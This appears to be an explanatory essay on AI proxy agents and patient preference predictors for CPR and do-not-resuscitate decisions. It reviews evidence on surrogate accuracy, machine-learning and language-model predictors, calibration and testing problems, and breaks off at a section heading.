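# AI proxy agents for end-of-life treatment decisions: human control and agent autonomy

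## Who decides about CPR when the patient cannot speak?

An AI proxy agent is a computer system that a person instructs while well, so that it can represent their wishes about medical treatment after illness leaves them unable to decide. It extends older ways of giving patients a say in advance: written instructions, representatives whom the patient appoints, and statistical models that estimate what a patient would choose. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a heart that has stopped, is the clearest case for such a system, because the patient is always unconscious when it is needed.

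Mr Dunne, a hypothetical patient, is 83 and has heart failure and dementia. He needs help to wash and dress, and an ambulance has brought him to hospital with pneumonia. He recognises his daughter and can tell a nurse that he is cold, but he cannot hold on to an explanation of CPR long enough to give an answer. His heart may stop tonight, and somebody has to decide whether the staff should try to restart it.

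### What CPR can do for him

CPR combines chest compressions, electric shocks and assisted breathing, but it does not treat the illness that stopped the heart. The compressions push blood round the body and have to be hard enough that they often break ribs. A shock can end certain abnormal heart rhythms and let a normal one resume. A mask or a tube in the windpipe carries oxygen to the lungs.

*Duration of cardiopulmonary resuscitation and outcomes for adults with in-hospital cardiac arrest* covers 348,996 adults whose hearts stopped in hospital between 2000 and 2021. Staff got the heart beating again in 66.9% of cases, but only 22.6% of the patients left hospital alive. The reported survival rate is higher in Thailand, where *Nationwide analysis of mortality predictors following in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that 33.3% of 190,271 older patients who received CPR between 2016 and 2024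 survived to discharge. However, the Thai data come partly from discharge codes, and hospitals in different countries may differ in whom they try to resuscitate, so the gap may have little to do with the quality of the CPR.

For someone as frail as Mr Dunne, the odds are much worse. Clinicians grade frailty on a nine-point scale, and *Cardio pulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in the frail* compares outcomes by grade in two periods. Among frail patients (grades 5 to 9), 5 of 39 left hospital alive in 2017–18 and none of 14 in 2020–21. Among patients who were not frail, 16 of 35 left hospital alive in the first period and 14 of 35 in the second. Three of the five frail survivors were cardiology patients; only 2 of the 33 frail patients elsewhere in the hospital survived. These numbers are too small to give a precise rate, but the pattern is consistent with a larger study of people whose hearts had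 stopped outside hospital. Of 1,216 such patients who reached intensive care, 6.1% of the frail had a good neurological outcome after 30 days, against 24.4% of the others, according to an abstract in *Global health research abstracts* (2023).

Outcomes are similar in advanced cancer. *Prior Advanced Care Planning and Outcomes of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* follows 100 patients who received CPR in the emergency department of a cancer centre. Of these, 15 left hospital alive, and 94% were dead within three months. Half of those whose hearts restarted died within about 26 hours. At a Brussels cancer institute, 88% of 68 patients died in hospital after CPR (Geelhand De Merxem et al., *Proceedings of Reanimation 2023, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress*, 2023).

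All these rates probably overstate how well CPR works. The American Heart Association's registry of in-hospital arrests leaves out patients who had an order against resuscitation, according to the methods section of *Association Between Maximum Temperature 24 Hours After Resuscitation and Survival*. The remaining patients are likely to be fitter than those excluded.

### The decision comes before the emergency

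Hospitals attempt CPR by default on anyone whose heart stops because, without circulation, the brain begins to suffer lasting damage within minutes. That leaves no time to call the family, find a form recording the patient's wishes and weigh the decision. Wrongly withholding CPR also cannot be undone, whereas a team that wrongly starts it can withdraw treatment later, although the patient may by then have spent their last days on a ventilator.

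The only exception to the default of attempting CPR is a DNR ("do not resuscitate") order, a clinician's instruction, written in advance, not to attempt it. The order covers CPR alone, so Mr Dunne could have one and still receive antibiotics and oxygen. The decision about CPR is therefore made before his heart stops, when a doctor on the ward does or does not write the order, and if nobody raises the question, he will get CPR.

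If Mr Dunne had decision-making capacity, the doctor would ask him. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision at the time it must be made. A man can therefore have capacity to choose his lunch but lack it for CPR, or lack it tonight with a fever and regain it next week. Patients often lack capacity when these questions arise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which older people in hospital needed someone else to decide at least half of the time. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can take part in that decision.

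The same article describes the order that most Western systems follow. An advance directive comes first. This is a document in which the patient stated which treatments he accepts or refuses if he loses capacity. If there is none, a human proxy (many sources say "surrogate") decides. The patient appoints the proxy, or the law picks one from among the relatives. Mr Dunne's proxy is his daughter. She is supposed to apply substituted judgment, which means deciding as he would have decided. When too little is known about his wishes, the standard becomes best interests, meaning what is best for him overall. His wishes are then one consideration or the main one, depending on the legal system.

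Substituted judgment and best interests can lead to different decisions. Suppose Mr Dunne always said he would take any chance, however small, of seeing his granddaughter again. Substituted judgment then favours CPR, but a doctor who expects three days of intensive care followed by death may think CPR is clearly not in his best interests. Under substituted judgment, his daughter should report her father's view rather than the doctor's or her own. Her report matters so much because, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, often no option is medically superior and the right choice depends on how the particular patient would trade length of life against its quality.

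### How well proxies know

To test a proxy's accuracy, researchers ask a competent patient which treatments he would want in a set of hypothetical illnesses, then separately ask the proxy to predict his answers. They use hypothetical illnesses because a patient who cannot speak cannot tell them whether the proxy's decision matches what he wants at that moment. In one example, the patient is in a coma after a major stroke, on a breathing machine for months, with little hope of waking. Researchers ask whether the doctor should try to revive him if his heart stops.

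Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed all 16 studies of this type that they could find, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient–proxy pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Proxies predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's 95% confidence interval as 63% to 72%, and its accuracy figures as 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for scenarios about dementia, the harder position, which Mr Dunne's daughter is in. Proxies were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them than when the law would have picked them, or when the pair had talked about treatment beforehand. In several studies doctors predicted less accurately than the proxies, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) noted in *How Should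 Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. They also suspected that the real figure is lower than 68%, because relatives at a bedside have to cope with grief and unfamiliar medical facts, unlike volunteers filling in a questionnaire.

Later work has found similar accuracy. Clayton and colleagues reviewed studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment and found a median accuracy of 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75%. Results ranged from 33% to 100%, but the 100% came from a group of eight pairs. One study in their review gave 53 pairs a dementia scenario, and 72% of the proxies were right about CPR.

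Raw percentages of this sort can mislead, however. If nearly every patient wants a treatment, a proxy who always answers yes will score well while knowing nothing about the person. A study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how far this can go. In one scenario 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their proxies predicted correctly in 96% of cases. But 195 patients had chosen the drug, and proxies had predicted it for 195. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

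κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, so κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or roughly 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The proxies identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

The same caution applies to CPR, where the people most at risk from a wrong guess are those who would refuse what most others accept. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had also taken part in the survey. About 63% wanted CPR if their heart stopped in their current state of health. Asked about their partner's wish, 27.3% got it wrong, and others said they had no idea. Answering yes for every partner would have been wrong in roughly 37% of cases, so the couples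 knew something about each other but did only modestly better than that blanket answer. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes "rather" or "very" well, and these confident respondents scored about half a point higher than the others on a three-point scale.

### Why they get it wrong

Part of the explanation is that people rely on their own experience and values instead of the patient's stated wishes. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* (Goldberg et al., 2025) examined the reasons that 3,931 American adults gave after choosing between comfort care and life-extending care for a fictional patient. Many reasoned this way, including a man whose explanation began "If I was confined to bed for the rest of my life". Earlier statistical results from the survey also showed that respondents tended to choose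 what they would want for themselves when the patient's wishes were unclear. The study is limited evidence about real proxies because the respondents had never met the patient and so had less to draw on than a daughter would. The researchers also coded only the first 200 answers by hand before giving the full set to ChatGPT-4o.

Relatives may also give prolonging life more priority than patients do. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of relatives marked prolonging life as a priority, compared with 37.2% of patients. More patients than relatives marked not being a burden to others (75.2% compared with 58.6%). In one of the dementia studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, proxies again underestimated how much the patient cared about not being a burden.

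Some proxies decide by what they think is best for the patient instead of trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of proxies gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced proxies said they had decided by the patient's best interests and would have had no use for a prediction. The 68% figure measures how accurately people predict patients' wishes when researchers ask them to. These findings give reason to expect that real decisions match patients' wishes less often.

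Making these decisions is also hard on proxies. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* reports on a 2011 review by David Wendler and Annette Rid of 40 studies covering 2,854 proxies. At least a third of the proxies had suffered emotionally from making the decision, mostly through stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen rightly. HealthDay's account of the review adds that the effects could last for months and sometimes years. Nine of the studies also recorded benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped. Knowing which choice fitted the patient's wishes was what most often lightened the burden.

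### Why paperwork has not solved it

Mr Dunne could have addressed his daughter's uncertainty by telling her what he wanted, and preferably writing it down. Advance care planning means discussing and recording wishes about future treatment before capacity is lost. Under the definition that Clayton and colleagues use, which an international panel agreed in 2017, people identify their values, think through what serious illness would mean, talk to family and clinicians, and review what they have recorded.

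Many people never complete an advance directive. In the trial *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, only about a third of patients had one at the start, even though they were already seriously ill. Help with planning can raise completion. Among patients who received this help and reported back at discharge, 92% had a directive, against 33% in the comparison group.

A completed directive is no use to hospital staff if the form is at home when they need it, and wishes that a patient has shared with a doctor may never become an order. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports that, in one multicentre study, patients' expressed preferences agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

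An earlier statement may also not fit the patient's current condition. Suppose Mr Dunne once signed a statement refusing CPR if he were ever in a permanent coma. He is now confused, frail and feverish with pneumonia, from which he may recover, and the statement doesn't cover this situation. The Swiss survey shows how easily such gaps arise: 94.6% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely ever to regain capacity, yet most wanted CPR. These answers can be consistent, because the CPR question concerned the respondent's present health and the other concerned a hopeless state, though Meier and colleagues treat them as inconsistent. Mr Dunne's condition is somewhere between the two, so neither answer settles his case. His wishes may also have changed since he signed.

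*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) tested whether a proxy can use a directive, even an imperfect one, as a guide to what the patient would want. The study recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a proxy the patient had chosen, usually a spouse or child, and randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, the proxy predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios without seeing a directive. In the other four groups, the proxy first read a directive the patient had completed, which was either a list of treatment choices for particular scenarios or a statement of general values. Half of these pairs also discussed the directive. None of these approaches significantly improved the proxies' accuracy for any treatment or scenario. Among pairs where the patient had no earlier directive, discussion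 made proxies feel that they understood more and made them more comfortable.

Ditto's randomized study is the strongest evidence on this point, and it is discouraging. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* also reports no statistically significant gain, though agreement held steady or rose on all 12 questions after the discussion. Clayton and colleagues, however, list five studies in which planning was associated with better prediction. In one of these, with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the pair had talked in detail about end-of-life care. Unlike Ditto's study, most such comparisons cannot separate the effect of talking from other differences between families that talk and families that don't. Showing proxies what the illness looks like may help. In a small experiment in the same review, all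 the proxies who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a verbal description. With only 14 pairs, the experiment proves little, but perhaps some proxies know the person well enough and fail to picture the illness.

### When there is no daughter

Clinicians call patients unrepresented when they have no usable directive, no appointed proxy, and no relative who can legally decide for them and whom the hospital can reach. How many there are depends on who counts as available. In the hospital planning trial, about three quarters of the severely ill patients had appointed a proxy. The remaining quarter is an upper limit on the unrepresented share, because most people who appoint nobody still have a relative who can legally decide for them. *Health care agents*, from MedlinePlus, advises Americans to name one or two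 backups so that someone can be reached.

If no chosen representative can decide, MedlinePlus lists health care providers, hospital administrators, a court-appointed guardian or a judge as people who may. Appointing a guardian or going to a judge takes time, which a man with pneumonia may not have. In practice, if Mr Dunne has no representative, the decision depends on the ward doctor, who met him yesterday. Unless that doctor writes a DNR order, Mr Dunne will receive CPR by default if his heart stops.

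### What an AI proxy agent is meant to add

Earp and colleagues propose a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) trained further on material by or about one person, so that it can estimate what that person would choose. They hope it would predict more accurately than relatives do, and that a proxy would feel less alone with the decision if she had an estimate drawn from her own father's words. An AI proxy agent would go further, because Mr Dunne would have instructed it himself, perhaps over many conversations covering more illnesses than a form has room for. It could answer questions about the case that arose, and it would be available when the doctor was deciding whether to write the order. For an unrepresented patient, it might be the only source in the room with any information about him.

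The evidence on human proxies bears on each of these hopes. An agent that is right 70% of the time would only match the relatives, and even a much higher score would mean little if the agent predicted what most people want and missed those who want something else. Comfort is also a poor guide to accuracy, since the proxies in Ditto's trial felt surer after talking but were no more accurate. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can confirm an answer with a patient who has lost capacity. Researchers therefore have to test the agent as they test relatives, on people who can still say what they want.

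## How can a system predict a patient's choice, and how often is it right?

Researchers have proposed three ways to estimate what a patient such as Mr Dunne would choose. A system can compare him with similar people who answered a survey, learn from his own writings and medical records, or use answers he gave to medical dilemmas while he was well. In most tests so far, the better systems have been right between 70% and 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68% for human proxies. The tests used different questions and participants, though, so a higher score may reflect easier questions rather than a better system.

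### Predicting from similar people

A preference predictor estimates a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Shalowitz and colleagues outlined one in 2007, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler published a fuller proposal in 2014 that starts with a large survey. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), respondents would report their age, gender, education, religion and similar characteristics, along with their health, general values and relevant experiences. They would also say which treatments they would want in a range of hypothetical illnesses. When a patient later loses capacity, a clinician enters his characteristics and medical situation, and the predictor returns the probability that he would want the treatment.

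The simplest computation is a count. Suppose 200 men over 80 answered a question about CPR in moderate dementia, and 84 of them wanted it. The estimate for Mr Dunne would then be 42%. But each further characteristic shrinks the comparison group, and after ten of them only two or three men may remain. Statisticians therefore usually fit a formula to everybody's answers at once. In logistic regression, a common choice, the probability *p* of wanting CPR is

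*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ))

Each *x* stands for a characteristic, such as age, and each *b* is a weight. A computer finds the weights that make the formula best fit the survey answers, so a characteristic unrelated to people's choices gets a weight near zero. For a yes-or-no prediction, the system usually answers yes when *p* is above 0.5.

Shalowitz's team had no such survey, so they tested a cruder predictor, a single rule drawn from opinion polls. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The team applied the rule to scenarios from the published studies of proxies. The rule used no information about the individual patient, but it was right in 78.5% of cases, while the relatives acting as proxies were right in 78.4%. The team suspected that both figures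 were well above 68% because many of these scenarios were easy ones about current health or coma. They also left out health states that the polls had not covered, which favoured the rule.

The rule makes wrong predictions for people with minority views. In one of the polls, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and the rule is wrong about anyone in the remaining quarter who would. It also gives no clear answer for Mr Dunne, who can talk and recognise his daughter but cannot remember an explanation long enough to use it.

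### A predictor for CPR

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first preference predictor to use machine learning. Using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, they trained three models, each for a different situation, to predict whether a person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. A simple model used demographic data, a clinical model used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a personalised model added richer information about the person's preferences.

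Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, gives examples of these inputs. The clinical data included smoking, body mass index and cancer screening. The personal data included how much people minded being a burden or dying alone, how often they prayed and how lonely they were. All of this is survey data, so the study's personalised model is still a statistical model of many people's answers, with more variables than the simple one.

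The team used fivefold cross-validation to test the models on people outside the training data. They split the participants into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been tested. The best mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. The podcast's hosts, speaking from memory, gave approximate accuracies of 58% for the partners, above 60% for the demographic model and above 70% for the personalised model. They also report that demographic details such as age and sex predicted choices better than values or medical history.

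The standard deviation describes how much the score varied between test groups. The sampling error for 1,811 people is somewhat larger, about two points either way. Starke's team also compared several machine-learning techniques to find the best performer, which tends to inflate the top score a little.

The models may have outperformed partners partly because of how the study counted partners who answered "I don't know". According to the podcast, about 800 participants had a partner in the study, and many of those partners gave that answer, whereas a model always makes a prediction. Among the Swiss couples whom Meier and colleagues studied, 27.3% of respondents were wrong about their partner's wish. If that rate also held for Starke's couples, and 58% of partners were right, then about 15% had no opinion, and those who did answer were right about 68% of the time, close to the best model.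 On these rough numbers, the model would help most in families where nobody has any idea what the patient would want, and much less where somebody is willing to answer.

### What a blanket answer would score

A predictor also has to be right more often than simply giving everyone the most common answer. Two analyses of the Swiss survey found that most respondents wanted CPR. The share was 65.2% of 1,469 respondents in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, after weighting to represent the population, and 58.6% of 1,430 in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*. Predicting that everyone wants CPR would therefore be right roughly 59% to 65% of the time.

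The useful quantity is the share of the blanket answer's errors that the model removes:

(model accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Starke's best model makes about 16% fewer errors than a blanket yes with the higher baseline, (0.706 − 0.652) / 0.348, and about 29% fewer with the lower one. Its predictions therefore contain some real information about who wants CPR, but it still misjudges most of the people whom a blanket yes would misjudge, or makes new errors in their place. If the demographic model scored only a little above 60%, it may have been no more accurate than the blanket answer.

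An accuracy figure also doesn't show which people a predictor gets wrong. Suppose 63 of 100 people want CPR and 37 would refuse it. Predicting that everyone wants CPR would be right for 63 people and wrong for all the refusers. Two other predictors could each be right about 70 people but make different errors. One might identify 20 of the refusers but wrongly predict refusal for 13 people who want CPR. The other might identify only 9 refusers but wrongly predict refusal for only 2 people. If doctors wrote DNR orders based on these predictions, the first predictor would spare more people unwanted CPR, but it would also leave 13 people who wanted CPR to die without it if their hearts stopped.

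The most common answer also differs between groups. *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations* found that 54.6% of the Swiss professionals surveyed would choose a DNR order for themselves, so predicting that everyone would want resuscitation would be wrong for most of them. A model can also lose accuracy when it is used for people in a different position from those it was trained on. Mr Dunne needs help to wash and dress. Only 87 of the 1,430 respondents in the second Swiss analysis had any limitation in daily activities of this kind, so a model could do badly on all 87 with little effect on its overall score.

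### Training a language model on one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a patient's choice from material about that patient. It describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if a survey showed that most women like her would refuse, her own emails and past decisions might show that she would accept, and a personalised predictor is meant to detect that difference.

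The input is any text by or about the patient that they have agreed to share, which could include emails, blog posts, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and treatment decisions in their health records. Earp's team also suggest more direct material, such as answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or games in which people repeatedly trade one outcome against another. After the patient loses capacity, relatives could add their own answers about what the patient would want.

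The computation is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model a little further on this material. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal weights, written θ, to reduce

*L*(θ) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over the *T* words of the person's text. The loss *L* is large when the model gives low probability to the words the person actually wrote, and training brings it down. Developers can make medical material count for more by running it through training more often than, say, a shopping history.

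Somebody then describes the patient's condition to the model and asks what he would want. Earp's team want the model to give the treatment he would probably choose and to estimate how he would want the decision made, for instance how much his family should be involved. It should also indicate how certain and how strong these preferences are.

The formula rewards the model for predicting the person's words, which is a weakness in the proposal. A model can become very good at this by copying his vocabulary and sentence length without learning whether he would accept a ventilator. In early experiments, one model fine-tuned on the published work of three of the proposers imitated their style and arguments, and another gave answers convincingly like those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Earp's team acknowledge that these experiments concerned writing and argument, not medical choices.

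Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised a related worry that a fine-tuned model might revert to the views most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view. Such a model would sound like Mr Dunne while giving the majority's answer. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues say that developers can control how strongly the personal material changes the model by choosing how many layers of the network to update and how long to train them, but that only testing can show how well this works.

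It is also unclear how much useful evidence an ordinary person leaves behind. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the personalised predictor faces a dilemma. Suppose Mr Dunne once emailed a friend that he would never want a machine to breathe for him. His daughter could read that email herself. If he wrote only about football and the garden, the model may have nothing relevant to learn from. A model might still help between these extremes by finding scattered remarks in thousands of messages that no relative would have time to read. Earp's team imagine it quoting a dated email as its reason, so that the family can judge whether the remark is relevant. Language models sometimes invent such details, so the family would also need to see the original.

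Earp's team had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype when they wrote their 2026 reply. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, where some of the team work, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure is comparable with the proxies' 68% only if participants made their choices before they saw the system's answer, because reading a well-argued recommendation first may have persuaded them to agree with it.

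### Giving a language model the person's answers

Prompting a language model is quicker than fine-tuning it because the model's weights don't change. The prompt contains the person's answers to medical dilemmas, perhaps with ratings of their values and explanations in their own words, followed by a new case. The model returns a choice, often with reasons and a stated level of confidence. If the person adds an answer, the next prediction can take it into account. ACPAgent, the system in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), includes people's answers in later prompts because fine-tuning would have been too slow for a live conversation.

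Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, measured how much a model can learn from such examples. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several ways, so that researchers can work out how much each difference matters to them. The options were cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. The team used real patients' answers to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with 48 choices. They gave GPT-4 28 of each patient's choices and asked it to predict the other 20.

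GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%), and 69.9% of the time when the 28 examples were picked at random. With only 5 examples, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance between two options. It reached 64% with 10 and then levelled off. A short questionnaire with five dilemmas would therefore have given the model very little information. GPT-4 was also less accurate when the difference between the two treatments was less obvious, so it was least reliable when the choice was close.

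In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), Cheng's team tested whether GPT-4 could also predict the choices of patients who differ from one another. They generated 605 synthetic patients from a study of kidney transplants. Each patient made six choices between two kidneys, which differed in the waiting time and in how long they would work well or poorly. The team gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices and had it predict one it had not been shown. It was right 75.5% of the time after one example, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

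These scores are higher than in the cancer study, but GPT-4 reached most of that accuracy after a single example, and four more added only 4.5 points. Since one choice reveals little about a person, GPT-4 was probably relying mostly on what nearly everyone wants from a kidney, and only partly on what set one patient apart. In the study, GPT-4's summary of the different types of patient did match the groups that the original researchers had identified, but a model can describe such groups well and still put a particular patient in the wrong one.

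Testing on synthetic patients also limits a predictor's expected accuracy to below 100%. The kidney study assigned each patient weights for different features of a kidney, then generated choices with some randomness. If a patient's weights gave him an 80% chance of picking the first kidney, even a predictor given the exact weights would be right only 80% of the time. Synthetic patients also lack much of what makes real people hard to predict, such as changing their minds halfway through or choosing for a reason unrelated to the listed features.

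When a person's answers are choices over a short list of features, researchers could also fit a logistic regression to them. A language model should have an advantage when the answers are free text, which the regression cannot process.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), however, argues that richer descriptions of a person fail to make language models accurate about that individual. It reviews 77 papers that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents, and separates checks on group averages from checks on whether a model predicts the same person's answers across several questions. The group checks are much easier to pass, because a model that predicted the average answer to each question for every respondent could reproduce a survey's averages perfectly and contain no information about Mr Dunne.

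### A test against the patients' own proxies

In an August 2026 study of "dilemma training", Thiha and colleagues recruited 12 patient-proxy pairs and compared an agent with the proxies, who would otherwise decide for the patients. The agent used the patient's ratings of their values, answers to dilemmas and free-text explanations, and predicted the patient's choice correctly 81.7% of the time. Unaided proxies were right 55.0% of the time, and proxies who saw the agent's advice were right 61.7%.

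These percentages are consistent with 60 decisions in each condition, or five per pair. The counts and intervals below are calculated assuming 60 independent decisions per condition.

| Who predicted | Correct | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 49 of 60 | 81.7% | 70% to 89% |
| Proxy with the agent's advice | 37 of 60 | 61.7% | 49% to 73% |
| Proxy alone | 33 of 60 | 55.0% | 42% to 67% |

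The true uncertainty is probably greater, because five decisions by one patient are likely to resemble each other, so 60 decisions from 12 people provide less information than 60 from 60 people. A simple calculation that ignores this puts the agent's lead over unaided proxies at 27 percentage points, with an interval from about 11 to 43. That is good evidence that the agent did better than these particular proxies. But the proxies' 55% is low compared with the 68% in the larger review, so the questions may have been unusually hard for relatives, or these relatives may have been unusually poor at answering them.

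Advice from the agent helped the proxies much less than its accuracy would suggest. If they had copied its answers, they would have got 16 more decisions right. They got 4 more right, with an interval from 11 points worse to 24 points better, so the study cannot show that the advice helped. The proxies must often have kept their own answer when the agent's was correct. An agent that only advises may therefore change few decisions, however accurate it is. It would also be unreasonable to tell proxies to defer to the agent, since it was wrong nearly one time in five and they had no sure way of recognising when.

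Thiha's team also found that the agent scored 15 points higher with dilemma answers and free text than with value ratings alone, which would put the ratings-only version at about 67%. With so few decisions, the true gain could be close to zero or as much as 30 points. A gain is plausible, though, because a patient can rate both independence and survival as very important and has to choose between them only when given a dilemma.

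Nolan, Balch and colleagues investigate systems that start from a patient's general values in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They want to help relatives and clinicians who misread a patient's values or project their own onto him, often under stress and time pressure. But a recommendation can fit a patient's stated values and still differ from his choice. A man who puts independence first might refuse CPR because he fears ending up in a nursing home, or accept it because he hopes to return to his own home. A test of such recommendations would have to ask patients what they would choose, as well as asking clinicians whether the advice seems to respect the patient's values.

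### How sure is the prediction?

A doctor deciding whether to write a DNR order needs to know how far to trust the answer for this patient, and average accuracy does not settle that. A predictor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. To check this, researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

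ECE = Σ (*n*_g / *N*) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here *n*_g is the number of predictions in group *g* and *N* is the total. A value of zero means that confidence equals accuracy in every group.

In the kidney study, GPT-4's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 after one example, and its accuracy was 75.5%. After three and five examples, its confidence was around 79, and its accuracy was 78.2% and 80.0%. These averages match closely, but that does not make the model calibrated. Suppose it reported 79 for every patient, and was right about 95% of those with ordinary preferences and 63% of those with unusual ones. If the two groups were the same size, its average confidence would match its average accuracy exactly, but a doctor relying on it would trust its predictions too little for the first group and too much for the second. Cheng and colleagues say that calibration needs further work.

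A predictor can also be calibrated but useless. If 63% of people want CPR, a system that reports a 63% chance for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one person from another. A good predictor gives high probabilities to some people and low ones to others while staying calibrated. If such a predictor gave Mr Dunne a 95% chance of refusing CPR, his doctor would have useful evidence about his choice, but a 55% chance would barely help with the decision.

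The wording of the prompt can also change these numbers. In the kidney study, GPT-4 made predictions for the wrong choice until the researchers refined their instructions. Critics of the personalised predictor point out that a prompt's politeness or choice of words can change a model's output, although neither has anything to do with the patient. Earp and colleagues accept the problem and suggest that clinicians choose from a set of tested prompts. Clinicians could also give the system the same case in several wordings. If it predicts that Mr Dunne would want CPR under one wording and refuse it under another, the confidence stated for either prediction doesn't deserve much weight.

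### What counts as the right answer

All these scores treat a person's answer to a hypothetical question as the correct one, but many people answer with a mistaken idea of what CPR can do. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to leave hospital alive after CPR. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjusting for social, regional and health differences. The survey alone cannot prove that this knowledge changed their minds, since people who already disliked the idea of CPR may have read more about it.

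*A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions* (Becker) gives stronger evidence. It compared usual care in Swiss hospitals with conversations in which trained doctors explained the likely outcomes and helped patients decide. Patients who had these conversations were 1.37 times as likely to choose a DNR order. A model that learns from survey answers may therefore correctly predict what Mr Dunne would have ticked on a form but not what he would have chosen after such a conversation. Training it on more survey answers of the same kind would not correct this.

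People also answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. If patients repeat only 80% of their own answers two weeks later, a system that scores 80% may have little room to improve. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as those people repeated them two weeks later. This relative score is not comparable with the raw percentages for proxies, and the study's questions covered general attitudes and preferences, not treatment.

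A patient who never regains capacity cannot confirm a prediction, and even one who recovers may not be able to, because the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp's team suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older material, compare them with what each person says shortly before the loss, and ask again if the person recovers. Some of the critics whom Funer and Hempeler review want to test in practice whether patients receive care that fits their goals and whether fewer people regret the decision.

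Follow-up in hospitals would give a biased record of mistakes, though. Mr Dunne can complain if a system wrongly predicts that he wants CPR and he survives with capacity. But if it wrongly predicts that he would refuse and his doctor writes a DNR order, he dies when his heart stops and nobody discovers the mistake. Developers who used such complaints to correct the system would see only unwanted resuscitations, and each correction would make it more likely to predict refusal.

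## What happened when people trained an AI agent to decide about CPR for them?

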